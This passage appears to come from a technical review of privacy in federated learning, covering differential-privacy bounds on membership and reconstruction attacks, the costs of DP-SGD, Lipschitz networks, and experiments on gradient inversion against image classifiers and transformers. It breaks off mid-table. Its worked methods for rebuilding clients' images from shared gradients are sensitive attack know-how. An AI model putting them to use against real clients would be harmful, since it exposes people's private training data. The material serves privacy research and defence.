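Random sampling is difficult to arrange with phones because a server can only use devices that are idle and connected. Sampling also gives no privacy benefit against whoever selects the clients, since they know who took part. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, describe DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader), an alternative that doesn't need sampling. It adds noise that is correlated across rounds, so that the total requires less of it, and limits how often each client takes part, but the server has to keep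 a correct record of the earlier noise and each client's history throughout training.

### What a membership attack can achieve

Suppose an attacker looks at the trained model and has to say whether Anna's record was in the training data. Let $S$ be the set of outputs for which the attacker says yes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability of a yes when the record was there, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability of a yes when it was not. These are the two sides of the definition, so

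$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \delta$$

For an epsilon of 1, a delta of 0.00001 and an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate is at most 2.718 × 0.001 + 0.00001, or about 0.27%. Such an attacker would miss Anna's record more than 99.7% of the time.

At an epsilon of 8, the right-hand side is 2.98, which is no limit on a probability at all. Applying the definition to the attacker's "no" gives a second inequality,

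$$\mathrm{TPR} \le 1 - \frac{1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \delta}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and this allows a true positive rate of up to 99.97%. The proof therefore excludes almost nothing at this false positive rate, although a real attack may do far worse than the limit.

When delta is zero, an attacker guessing between two equally likely possibilities has at most an $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ chance of being right. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (Guo, Karrer and colleagues, 2022) gives this limit as 53% for an epsilon of 0.1 and 88% for an epsilon of 2.

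These limits hold for each person separately. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, stress that they apply to every dataset and every target record, and that the probabilities come only from the randomness of training and of the attacker. Except for the allowance in delta, a small epsilon therefore protects even unusual records, whose leaks an average score would hide.

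### What a reconstruction attack can achieve

Reconstruction is harder than a yes-or-no guess, so the same guarantee limits it more strongly. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, start from the chance $\kappa$ that an attacker would produce a close enough copy of the record without seeing the model. Under differential privacy with a delta of zero, they prove that the chance after seeing the model is at most

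$$\gamma = \kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}$$

If training had left the record out, the model would contain nothing about it, and the attacker could succeed with probability at most $\kappa$. Including the record can multiply the probability of any event, including a successful reconstruction, by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the attacker's probability of success is at most $e^{\varepsilon}\kappa$. A non-zero $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to this limit.

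The table uses a delta of 0.00001 for membership and zero for reconstruction. The last column could represent a licence plate with four unknown digits, an example from Hayes and colleagues, since an attacker may want only the plate from a picture.

| Epsilon | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Reconstruction, prior chance 1 in 1,000,000 | Reconstruction, prior chance 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.0003% | 0.03% |
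| 4 | 5.5% | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.3% | 30% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.2% | almost no limit |

An epsilon of 8 is therefore weak protection for the fact that Anna took part and fairly strong protection for a record that nobody could have guessed. The strength of the protection depends on $\kappa$, which describes the attacker's knowledge and is not controlled by any training procedure. Balle and colleagues show that when the data have many dimensions and the attacker knows little beyond their overall scale, even an epsilon far above 10 leaves a negligible chance of reconstruction. That assumption is optimistic for photographs, since an attacker knows what photographs look like.

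DP-SGD does not satisfy the version with a delta of zero, because normally distributed noise puts no upper limit on the likelihood ratio. Balle and colleagues prove a similar bound for Rényi differential privacy, a variant that limits an average of the likelihood ratio instead of its maximum and that many accountants for DP-SGD use. Hayes and colleagues derive a much tighter bound directly from the sampling rate, the noise and the number of rounds. They gave the attacker a list of ten candidate images, one of which was in the training data, so a blind guess succeeds 10% of the time. At an epsilon of 4, the formula $\kappa e^{\varepsilon}$ exceeds 1 and so gives no limit. Their bound gives about 20% when each round samples 1% of the data and about 35% when it samples 99%. Their attack reached about 15% and 32%, so the bound is nearly tight. The two settings have the same epsilon and delta,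 so epsilon alone does not determine the risk of reconstruction.

Guo and colleagues prove a minimum for the attacker's error rather than a maximum for the chance of success. Suppose the secret is an age between 0 and 100 and the attacker's estimates are right on average. Under Rényi differential privacy with an epsilon of 2, the typical error is at least about 20 years. This minimum shrinks exponentially as epsilon grows, and at an epsilon of 8 it is less than one year. The bound does not cover attackers who combine the model with prior knowledge, because their estimates lean towards likely values and are not right on average.

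Bourne and Allison (2026) removed that restriction in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*. They put an upper limit on how many bits of information the noisy training run can reveal about a record, compare this with how uncertain the record was beforehand, and derive a minimum error for any attack. They report this minimum as a fraction of the error from guessing the average image, which is the best guess without the model. At an epsilon of 8, the fraction is between 0.68 and 0.75 on four image collections. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, it is still 0.51 at an epsilon of 16, where the model's accuracy was 96.1%, one percentage point below ordinary training.

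This bound does not depend on the architecture or the number of parameters. But it is an average over people, so particular records can leak more, and a reconstruction with half the error of an average face may still be recognisable. The bound is 0.59 at the same epsilon when computed with the features behind LPIPS, the perceptual score.

### Whether the guarantee fits federated learning

Liu and colleagues argue that differential privacy is a poor fit for preventing reconstruction in federated learning because it defends against an attacker who knows all the other records in the batch, and a server that receives an update usually doesn't. It also requires a lot of noise. For their network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, they show that the variance of the noise has to grow in proportion to $m$, because a wider network has a longer gradient.

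Clipping removes the growth they describe, but the underlying difficulty remains. Under DP-SGD, the noise on each weight has standard deviation $\sigma C$ whatever the size of the model, while a clipped gradient spreads its length $C$ over all the weights. In ResNet-18, with 11.7 million parameters, the typical entry of one clipped gradient is about 3,400 times smaller than $C$. Training still works because the gradients of many examples partly agree and add up over a large batch and many rounds, while the noise tends to cancel.

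Liu and colleagues are right that differential privacy assumes a stronger attacker than many cases require, and protecting against a stronger attacker reduces accuracy. But Balle and colleagues also proved a converse. If a procedure prevents exact reconstruction well enough even when the attacker has narrowed the record down to any two candidates, it must be differentially private. A weaker requirement is enough only if the server cannot narrow the possibilities that far, which is plausible for a holiday photograph but not for a medical record in which only one diagnosis is unknown.

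Attack accuracy is again an unreliable guide to how much noise is enough. Balle and colleagues trained a neural network to reconstruct the one training image they did not know from a finished model's weights. The attack worked on models trained without differential privacy but failed on those trained with it, even at large epsilons. Hayes and colleagues then attacked the noisy gradients from every round, and at large epsilons their reconstruction error was orders of magnitude lower than the earlier attack's. Their attack still only began to work well at an epsilon between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for small colour photographs.

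### Whom the noise protects against

The guarantee protects only against observers who see just the noisy output, so where the noise is added matters. With central noise, the server adds noise after collecting the updates, so a gradient inversion attack by the server would work exactly as it does without differential privacy.

Local noise is one of several ways to protect clients' updates from the server. Each client clips its update and adds noise before sending it. Every update then has to be private on its own, so the total noise is large. If 1,000 clients each add noise of size $s$, the noise on their sum has size $s\sqrt{1000}$, or about $32s$, whereas a trusted server would add only $s$.

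Distributed noise largely avoids this problem. Each client adds a small share, $s/\sqrt{1000}$ in this example, and secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum, which contains noise of size $s$. But the guarantee now depends on the clients adding their shares, and Takagi and Hasegawa point out that an attacker who controls many clients can leave those shares out. If 990 of the 1,000 clients are fake, the ten real ones supply noise of only $0.1s$.

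A trusted execution environment can instead add up the updates and apply the noise inside isolated hardware that the server's operator cannot inspect. Clients then have to trust the hardware and the code it runs. Takagi and Hasegawa show that this is not enough for DP-FTRL, because the hardware can lose its record of earlier rounds. A malicious server could restart it from an old state and repeat a round with different clients. Since the noise is correlated across rounds, comparing the results could reveal the earlier noise, and subtracting that noise would expose the updates. They propose that randomly chosen clients check the state before each round, so that a forged state has around a one in 100 million chance of passing.

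### What the proof takes for granted

A differential privacy guarantee applies to the algorithm in the proof, and the program that runs is often slightly different. Abadi and colleagues assume that each example enters each batch independently, but for efficiency they shuffle the data and cut it into batches. Béthune, Masséna and colleagues do the same in *DP-SGD Without Clipping* (2023). Both papers report the epsilon for independent sampling, so their proofs don't establish that epsilon for the training they ran.

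Tuning also leaks information about the private data, because developers usually train many models with different learning rates and clipping thresholds and use that data to choose the best. Béthune and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored the privacy loss from their own search. *StraightDP* (2026), a method for training image generators, avoids the problem by setting all such values on public data. The guarantee also requires that the noise be random, that clipping apply to every example, and that no unprotected statistic of the data, such as BatchNorm's running averages, leave the device.

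### What it costs

The accuracy lost to the noise depends heavily on the task and on how much the model learned beforehand from public data. Hayes and colleagues started with an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and then trained only its last layer on the private images, the 50,000 small training photographs of CIFAR-10.

| Epsilon | Accuracy |
|---|---|
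| 1 | 61.88% |
| 10 | 89.09% |
| 100 | 91.27% |
| No differential privacy | 93.91% |

Making the proof useful against membership inference lowered accuracy by about 32 points here. An epsilon of 10, where only the reconstruction bounds still guarantee some protection, lowered it by 5. According to Aerni and colleagues, current techniques could not combine an epsilon of 8 or less with high accuracy on the same images without public data. Some companies accept an epsilon of about 50, where the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ has 22 digits and the proof guarantees practically nothing.

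The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that DP-SGD also takes more computing time and memory, because it needs a separate gradient for every example rather than only their sum. Béthune and colleagues add that clipping distorts the average gradient, because examples that the model gets wrong tend to have the longest gradients, and clipping shrinks these the most.

### How structure can reduce the cost

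A model's structure can legitimately help here, because it affects how much accuracy the noise destroys. Some structures, however, are incompatible with the proof. BatchNorm in training mode lets one person's record change everybody else's gradient, so clipping no longer limits that record's influence. Developers therefore replace BatchNorm with GroupNorm, which normalises each example separately, as in the experiments in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026).

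Other structures are compatible but differ in how much accuracy they lose under noise. *StraightDP* caps the size of the vectors inside a transformer. This alone improved ordinary private training, and the improvement grew with the amount of noise. The clipping and the noise still provide the guarantee, so if the cap doesn't suit a model, that model loses accuracy but not privacy.

Lipschitz networks go further by making the structure part of the proof. A function is $K$-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in its input. If every layer has such a limit, the largest possible gradient can be calculated from the architecture, so clipping is unnecessary. Béthune and colleagues calculate it in two passes. The forward pass starts from the longest input that the system accepts and finds the longest vector that can reach each layer. The backward pass starts from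 the steepest possible slope of the loss and multiplies by each layer's limit. This gives a maximum gradient length for each layer, which replaces $C$ in setting the noise. After every update, the training program brings the weights back within their limits.

This works well only if the maximum is close to the real gradients, since the noise has to match the maximum. Small deviations from a limit of 1 per layer compound with depth. In a network of 50 layers, a limit of 1.1 gives a factor of 117, and the noise becomes much larger than the gradients. A limit of 0.9 gives a factor of 0.005, and hardly any signal gets through the network. Béthune and colleagues therefore set the limit to exactly 1 and use layers that preserve the length of the signal as nearly as possible. If the layers also have no biases, the maximum grows only with the square root of the depth.

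Across nine tabular datasets, their method scored lower than DP-SGD on six, the same on one and higher on two. The largest gap in each direction was about eight points out of 100. Its clearer advantage is speed, because the computation needed to enforce the limits does not depend on the batch size. They describe this as trading a bias in the training algorithm for a bias in the kinds of function the model can represent.

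Barczewski and Ramon (2023), in *DP-SGD with weight clipping*, take a similar approach but recalculate the limit from the current weights in each round. This allows less noise when the weights are small, and they report better results than earlier methods on a range of datasets. The limit, and so the noise, also depends on the type of each layer. A normalisation layer that divides by a very small spread could greatly magnify its input, so they never divide by less than 1. Adding a skip connection to a block raises the block's limit by 1. The extra signal from the connection may help an attacker, but it also raises the maximum gradient in a Lipschitz network, and the noise increases to match, so the privacy guarantee stays the same.

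Transformers do not fit this scheme directly, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz bound. Mistakes are also more serious than with clipping, because if the program miscalculates one layer's bound or skips a weight correction, the noise is too small and the guarantee fails.

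## Experiments that change the architecture

A Lipschitz network is unusual because its structure forms part of a privacy proof. For ordinary image models, the evidence that structure protects data comes from experiments in which researchers attack several models under the same conditions and compare what they recover. Valadi and colleagues make the strongest case of this kind in a paper published in 2025 and revised in 2026. Several of them work at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that develops federated-learning software.

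### Modern image models at full resolution

Valadi and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server that sees one client's update. They make the attack easier than usual by computing each update from a single image, giving the server the label, and leaving out dropout. The attack is the search that Geiping and colleagues introduced, with an extra penalty that pulls the guess towards the normalisation statistics of the client's image. The server takes these statistics from BatchNorm's running averages if the client shares them. Otherwise, it runs other images through the model, keeps those whose gradients best match the client's, and uses their statistics.

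Their main test covers five models trained on ImageNet. ViT-B/16 is the standard vision transformer, with 16-pixel patches. Swin-T is a transformer whose attention works within small windows, and SwinV2-T is its successor. MaxViT-T combines attention with convolutions, while ConvNeXt-T is a purely convolutional network with many design choices taken from transformers. The researchers drew five images at random and chose the one that leaked most from Swin-T. They then attacked each model on that image 30 times from different random starts, using an automated search to tune the attack.

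Swin-T leaked the most, with a reconstruction that showed coarse shapes and colours and had an SSIM of 0.387. ConvNeXt-T and SwinV2-T leaked only faint traces of colour. The reconstructions from MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 were noise, with an SSIM of 0.017 for ViT-B/16. When the client computed its gradient on two images instead of one, Swin-T's SSIM fell to 0.108 and its reconstruction was also noise.

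The attack was at least as strong as earlier public attacks. On ResNet-18 it reached an SSIM of 0.054, against 0.030 for the best earlier attack that others can reproduce, so a weak implementation does not explain the failures. The choice of image is a bigger weakness, because the ranking of five architectures is based on a single photograph, the one that leaks most from Swin-T. This tests Swin-T severely, but a different photograph might leak more from ViT-B/16. Geiping and colleagues found that leakage varies widely from image to image.

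### Normalisation and skip connections

Swin-T and ViT-B/16 differ in many ways, so comparing them does not show which feature matters. Valadi and colleagues therefore also compared pre-activation and post-activation versions of ResNet-18 with the same depth and width. With BatchNorm in training mode, they recovered recognisable content from the pre-activation version but nothing meaningful from the post-activation version. This fits the algebra of skip connections, since a pre-activation block leaves the skip path untouched. However, the post-activation version did leak when the client trained in inference mode.

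Du and colleagues removed skip connections one at a time from ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34. Removing a connection at any position made the attack's reconstructions much worse, and removing those near the input had the largest effect. Sometimes the reconstructions exceeded an LPIPS of 0.1, their threshold for an unrecognisable image. They also removed some of the connections in DenseNets, where each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. After a first round of removals, images that the attack had easily recovered became largely unrecognisable, and after a second round the attack recovered nothing.

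These controlled comparisons make it likely that skip connections help this kind of attack, but they do not support a general rule that models with skip connections leak. ViT-B/16 has 24 skip connections, two in each of its 12 blocks, and all of them pass their input on unchanged, yet the attack by Valadi and colleagues returned noise. Removing skip connections as a defence would also make deep networks train poorly.

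Du and colleagues then varied small details of a simple convolutional network and measured how well the attack worked after each change. A lower LPIPS score means the reconstruction is closer to the original image.

| Change to the network | LPIPS |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0044 |
| Remove max pooling | 0.0000 |
| Remove ReLU | 0.0011 |
| Enlarge filters from 3×3 to 4×4 | 0.0012 |
| Remove dropout | 0.0043 |
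| Increase padding from 1 to 2 | 0.0071 |
| Shrink filters to 2×2 | 0.0299 |
| Remove bias | 0.0327 |
| Increase padding to 3 | 0.0506 |
| Shrink filters to 1×1 | 0.1507 |

They explain the pattern by how much information about the input survives in the network's intermediate results. ReLU and padding put zeros there, and max pooling keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. They conclude that these details significantly affect a model's resistance, which is true of the relative scores. Removing the bias made the score about seven times worse, although removing dropout made no real difference. But by their threshold, only the change to 1×1 filters protected the image, and a network of 1×1 filters is a poor classifier because each filter looks at a single position.

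### Models that resisted until the attack changed

In some of these experiments, the same model appeared resistant or vulnerable depending on which part of the gradient the attack used. Du and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, an image classifier built from blocks that apply filters of several sizes side by side. With the full gradient, the attack scored an LPIPS of 0.267, so the model appeared resistant. With the gradient of only the first multi-filter block, which holds 1.14% of the parameters, the score fell to 0.086. Three other blocks gave scores between 0.080 and 0.090. They had seen the same effect in GoogLeNet.

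Du and colleagues take this as a sign that multi-filter blocks have especially informative gradients, and they advise auditors to look for such vulnerable parts. But anyone who ran only the standard attack would have judged Inception-v3 safe.

A similar reversal happened between the two versions of the paper by Valadi and colleagues. They attacked YOLOv8-nano, a small model that finds and labels objects in images. Object detectors might leak differently from classifiers because they produce many outputs per image and combine information from several resolutions. In the 2025 experiments, the unmodified model resisted the attack even with a single image and with BatchNorm in inference mode. They then replaced its complex modules with plain residual blocks, which made it shallower and more dependent on skip connections. The simplified model leaked in inference mode, while a pre-activation variant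 in training mode did not. The researchers concluded that the original architecture was "inherently robust" because of its depth and its lack of features that help an attacker.

In the revised paper, the unmodified YOLOv8-nano also leaks in inference mode. The earlier attack had failed because of rounding. The quantity that the attack minimises changes by only about 0.0000000001 between a random start and the true image. Single precision cannot distinguish numbers near 1 that differ by so little, so the search had no slope to follow. Double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits, restored the slope. The paper also reports that YOLOv8-nano still resists in training mode, as do two other detectors, RetinaNet and DETR. These results are useful but may not hold, because the 2025 result for inference mode looked just as solid until the researchers changed the arithmetic.

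### Convolutional networks and transformers

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about modern architectures. They compared convolutional networks and transformers of similar size on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. The attack's reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.095 for ResNet-50 and 0.989, a nearly perfect copy, for Swin-T. For a larger pair, ResNet-101 and Swin-S, the scores were 0.078 and 0.988. The transformers also leaked more in the few example reconstructions they show for ImageNet.

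A follow-up by Zhang and colleagues suggests that attention is not necessary for the leak, since ConvNeXt-T has no attention layers and still gave an SSIM of 0.967. They changed ResNet-50 step by step into this design and attribute the extra leakage mainly to the activation layers, the normalisation layers, and the stem (the first layers, which turn pixels into features). Valadi and colleagues instead observed that models with LayerNorm tended to be more robust than models with BatchNorm, but warn against reading this as causal.

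The main dispute is about image size. Valadi and colleagues argue that a model designed for large photographs behaves differently on tiny ones. ConvNeXt-T's stem normally cuts an image into 4×4-pixel squares, which leaves a 32×32-pixel image with only 64 positions. They replaced the stem with overlapping 3×3 filters that move one pixel at a time. This raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points, and the attack stopped working. The table compares Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, in the middle column, with those for adapted models.

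| Model | Designed for large images | Adapted to small images |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | SSIM 0.989 | Attack succeeds |
| ConvNeXt-T | SSIM 0.967 | Attack fails |
| ViT-B | PSNR 43.7 | Attack fails |

The objection is fair, because anyone who wanted an accurate model would make the change. Weight sharing may explain the effect, since the first layer's gradient sums one term per position, and the new stem has 1,024 positions instead of 64. But resolution cannot be the whole explanation, because Swin-T and SwinV2-T still leaked after the researchers adapted them.

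The mismatch was largest for ViT-B. Zhang and colleagues attacked it with the gradient of one type of layer at a time. The stem consists of the patch embedding and the position embedding, which is a vector for each patch position that the model adds to the patch's own vector.

| Gradient used in the attack | Parameters (millions) | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85.65 | 43.7 |
| Stem | 0.59 | 67.4 |
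| Attention | 28.34 | 39.6 |
| Fully connected (MLP) | 56.66 | 37.0 |
| Normalisation | 0.05 | 36.6 |
| Final classifier | 0.01 | 19.0 |

The patch size can be inferred from the parameter counts. A stem with 16-pixel patches and a hidden dimension of 768 needs 16 × 16 × 3 × 768 weights, or about 0.59 million, which leaves room for only a handful of position vectors. A full-size photograph has 196 patches, whose position vectors would add another 0.15 million. The model must therefore have cut each picture into just four patches, so its near-perfect reconstructions are little evidence of how well full-size photographs could be reconstructed.

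Zhang and colleagues conclude from the table that attention layers leak more than the other layers inside the transformer, but the evidence is thin. The attack scored 3 decibels higher with the attention gradients than with the normalisation gradients, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 for each, although attention has more than 500 times as many parameters. The result for the stem is more interesting. As with Inception-v3, the attack did better with only part of the gradient, scoring 24 decibels higher with the stem's gradient than with the full gradient.

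### Starting the search close to the answer

Valadi and colleagues also tested whether their attacks failed because the gradient lacked enough information or because the search went wrong. They started the search from the client's own image with varying amounts of random noise added, which gives the attacker far more help than it could have in practice. They reasoned that if the gradient contains enough information, the search should remove the noise and recover the original.

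They ran this test on CIFAR-10 with adapted models. With Swin-T, the search recovered the image accurately from every starting point. With ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, it recovered meaningful content only when at least 40% of the pixels were already correct. Even then, part of the improvement probably came from the penalty for rough images, which smooths away noise without using the gradient. With ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-T, the search sometimes moved away from the true image while the gradient match improved. Valadi and colleagues take this as support for their view that the gradients of modern models do not reliably contain enough information to reconstruct the input.

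That inference does not follow. The true image reproduces the client's gradient exactly, so its distance is zero. A search that starts from a noisy picture and ends at a different image with a smaller distance has found a better match than the noisy picture, but not a better match than the true image. It has stopped in a local minimum, where every small step makes the match worse. To show that the gradient does not determine the image, the researchers would need a clearly different image that matches the gradient as well as the true one does.

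The revised paper adds a more direct test, which measures the gradient distance at points along a straight line from a random start to the true image. At each point, it checks whether a step towards the true image improves the match more than random steps of the same size. The test needs about 4,000 gradient computations, compared with about 10,000 for one attack and 100,000 with tuning. Valadi and colleagues use it to distinguish models that give no signal towards the target from models whose signal is only local and does not single out one image. For ViT-B/16, they found a signal towards the true image, but the attack still failed.

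The probe is good at predicting whether a gradient-matching search will work, but it is less informative about what the gradient contains. The search may have no slope to follow even when only one input could have produced the gradient.

In the 2025 version, Valadi and colleagues called their negative results "empirical proofs of infeasibility". They argued that the failures were systematic, persisting across repeated runs, different starting points and long searches. They also argued that the core of the attack had not changed in seven years because the gradients set the limit. In the 2026 version, they describe the results as empirical evidence instead, which is more accurate. Thirty runs of the same search share the same weaknesses, so they are much weaker evidence than thirty independent attempts. The lack of progress on one search method also doesn't rule out attacks that calculate the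 answer without searching.

### Calculating the image from a vision transformer

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *APRIL*, found such a calculation for attention layers. The layer multiplies its input matrix $Z$ by three weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get its queries, keys and values. By the chain rule, the error signal of $Z$ is a sum of three terms, one for each of them. Multiplying that sum by $Z^{\top}$ turns each term into a gradient that the client sends:

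$$Z^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial Z} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_Q}W_Q^{\top} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_K}W_K^{\top} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_V}W_V^{\top}$$

The server has everything on the right. If it also had the error signal $\partial L/\partial Z$, it could solve a set of linear equations for $Z$, whatever the rest of the network looks like.

The position embedding can supply that error signal. The model adds a position vector to each token, so the same small change to either one has the same effect on the loss. The gradient of the position embedding therefore equals $\partial L/\partial Z$, and a client that trains the position embedding sends this gradient to the server. Once the server has $Z$, it subtracts the position vectors and inverts the patch embedding to get the pixels.

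The calculation needs four conditions:

1. The client trains the position embedding and shares its gradient.
2. The embedded tokens go straight into the first attention layer, without normalisation before it or a skip connection around it.
3. The hidden dimension is at least as large as the number of tokens.
4. The gradient comes from one image.

A standard ViT-B/16 satisfies the first condition. It also satisfies the third, since it has a hidden dimension of 768 and 197 tokens (196 patches and one classification token). It fails the second because it normalises the tokens before attention, so the three weight gradients depend on the normalised tokens, whose error signal the client does not send. The skip connection also adds a term to $\partial L/\partial Z$ that the equation leaves out.

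Lu and colleagues therefore demonstrated near-perfect recovery only on a network they had built without these features, and they acknowledge that the strong assumption limits the attack's use on real transformers. For the standard design, they used an ordinary search with an extra term that matches the direction of the position gradients. On 500 images from each dataset, it averaged an SSIM of 0.991 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.099 on ImageNet, so it mostly failed on large photographs. Three earlier attacks also did poorly on ImageNet, scoring between 0.029 and 0.062.

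Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Masked Jigsaw Puzzle Framework for Vision and Language Models*, applied the analytic attack to 1,000 ImageNet images using two smaller transformers, ViT-S and DeiT-S, and obtained an average SSIM of about 0.52 for both. A search-based attack on ViT-S gave 0.34, which suggests that solving equations recovers information that searching misses. But the standard forms of both models normalise before attention and have skip connections, and the experiment's description does not explain how the attack got around them. Ye and colleagues also report an SSIM of 0.59 for a DeiT-S without position embeddings, although the published method could not have read the error signal from that model. The rerun is therefore weak evidence about what a server could do with an ordinary client's gradient.

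A simpler calculation, using only the algebra of linear layers, does apply to the standard ViT-B/16. The patch embedding comes before any normalisation or skip connection, and its weight gradient is again $G = SX$, where the rows of $X$ are the patches. $G$ alone does not reveal the error signals $S$ to the server, but here the gradient of the position embedding does.

The two inputs from the earlier example, (3, 1, 2) and (0, 4, 4), can serve as two patches in a model with two neurons. The first neuron's error signals are 0.5 and -0.25, so its weight gradient is (1.5, -0.5, 0). The second neuron's are 1 and 0.5, so its weight gradient is (3, 3, 4). The position gradients contain all four error signals. Twice the first weight gradient plus the second is (6, 2, 4), which is twice the first patch. Subtracting the first patch from (3, 3, 4) leaves (0, 2, 2), which is half of the second patch.

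For a photograph in ViT-B/16, each pixel position within a patch gives 768 equations for 196 unknowns. The solution is exact if the 196 error signals are linearly independent. If they are nearly dependent, rounding errors grow, and measuring how much this matters in a trained model would require an experiment. Zhang and colleagues' strong result for the stem is consistent with this calculation, although their model had only four patches.

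An experiment by Lu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They attacked a transformer with 7,123,210 parameters while withholding part of the gradient. When they withheld the 6,528 values of the position gradient, the search produced what they call twin data, images that looked nothing like the original but had very similar gradients. The search did not produce twin data when they withheld the gradient of a whole transformer layer, about 590,000 values.

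For ViT-B/16 with a single image, the failure that Valadi and colleagues observed is thus poor evidence that the gradient lacks the information. Their conclusion is better supported for larger batches, because with two images each position gradient is the sum of two error signals and the calculation no longer separates the patches. The calculation also does not apply to models without a trained position embedding, such as ConvNeXt-T.

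Lu and colleagues recommend a fixed position embedding, or keeping its gradient on the device, as a low-overhead defence. Either change removes the shortcut, but both are structural defences like the others. The patch gradient still has a rank of at most 196, so it confines every patch of the photograph to a small part of the space of possible patches. A better attack might be able to use this to find the image, but twin data from one search cannot show whether it could.

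### What the negative results leave out

Valadi and colleagues studied only images, and they leave open whether their results carry over to other data. The results probably don't carry over to text, since *DAGER* recovers whole batches of sentences exactly. Valadi and colleagues also exclude malicious servers, arguing that clients can detect a doctored model.

Valadi and colleagues also exclude attackers who have learned what the client's kind of data looks like. This matters for transformers because the GradViT attack reconstructed full-size photographs from transformer gradients with the help of a separate, pretrained convolutional network. GradViT's developers reported that vision transformers leaked more than convolutional networks. Valadi and colleagues argue that a server in a privacy-sensitive project may lack such knowledge. That is reasonable for rare medical scans but less so for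 holiday photographs, since pretrained networks for ordinary pictures are freely available.

They leave open the possibility that gradients contain private information, and suggest that future work look for subtler leaks, such as attributes of the people in the data or patterns across several rounds. Zhang and colleagues found attribute leaks in finished models. An attacker could guess race from the internal features of a model trained to recognise gender in photographs of faces, with an accuracy of 69% for ResNet-50 and 73% for Swin-T.

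The same study also tested membership inference on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 28.5% of Swin-T's training images and 23.8% of ResNet-50's, even though gradient inversion could hardly reconstruct ResNet-50's images. Differential privacy with an epsilon of 4 would have capped the share of training images identified at 5.5%.

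## Experiments that change how clients train

Most of the experiments on architecture attacked one gradient from one or two images. In practice, a client usually trains on more data, takes many steps before sending an update, and starts from a model that other clients have already improved. Several of these conditions make standard attacks fail. Companies choose them to save bandwidth or raise accuracy, so any privacy they add is a side benefit.

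### Local steps

Du and colleagues measured how reconstructions worsen as a client takes more local steps. The client held four CIFAR-10 images, or eight from CIFAR-100, and used all of them at every step. One attack searched for the pixels directly, and the other searched for an input that would make a pretrained image generator produce the client's pictures. The generator kept the second attack's reconstructions looking roughly like photographs. The table shows LPIPS scores, with 0.1 again as the threshold for an unrecognisable image.

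| Local steps | CIFAR-10, pixels | CIFAR-10, generator | CIFAR-100, pixels | CIFAR-100, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.155 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.198 | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The attacks get worse because, as with any FedAvg update, the server receives only a sum. After two steps, that sum is

$$\frac{w_0 - w_2}{\eta} = g(w_0) + g(w_1)$$

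where $g(w)$ is the gradient of the client's data at the weights $w$. The server can calculate the gradient at $w_0$ for any guess, but $w_1$ never leaves the client. Eight steps add seven such terms, and the server cannot separate them. For a fully connected network with two classes, Du and colleagues derive the error of an attacker who mistakes the whole sum for $g(w_0)$, and they show that it builds up with the extra terms.

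That derivation concerns one mistake an attacker can make. The extra terms are computed from the same images, so they also contain information about those images. If the weights barely moved during the eight steps, all eight gradients would be nearly equal, and dividing the sum by eight would remove most of the error.

In a second test, the client split its data into batches and trained on each batch once. Du and colleagues compared an attacker who knew the batch size, and so could imitate the client's steps, with one who treated the client's training as a single step. With ten batches of four CIFAR-10 images, the scores were 0.143 and 0.145, so knowing the batch size hardly helped. But a client with more batches also had more images, so this test doesn't show how much of the attackers' difficulty came from the number of steps.

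### Attacks that model the hidden steps

Newer attacks no longer treat the update as a gradient at the initial weights. One from 2023, called SME (surrogate model extension), looks for a point on the straight line between the initial and final weights where the gradient of the guess matches the update. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *NL-SME*, let this point leave the line and average the gradients at two points around it. Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, average over seven points on a curve. After $T$ steps, they use the approximation

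$$\frac{w_0 - w_T}{\eta T} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} g(w_\tau) \;\approx\; \sum_{i=1}^{7} c_i\, \hat g\big(w(t_i)\big)$$

where $\hat g$ is the gradient of the guessed images and $w(t)$ is a curve from $w_0$ to $w_T$. The attack adjusts the bend of the curve together with the images. The $c_i$ are fixed weights that add up to 1.

To check the idea separately from the search, they took a client's real images and its whole sequence of weights. After 250 steps, the best single point on the true path gave a gradient at a cosine distance of 0.045 from the average. Averaging just two points on a fitted curve brought this down to 0.014. Their comparison of attacks on CIFAR-100 images, scored by PSNR, shows how much the choice of attack matters:

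| Attack | Year | 100 local steps | 250 local steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | 2020 | 15.0 | 12.3 |
| SME | 2023 | 21.9 | 18.3 |
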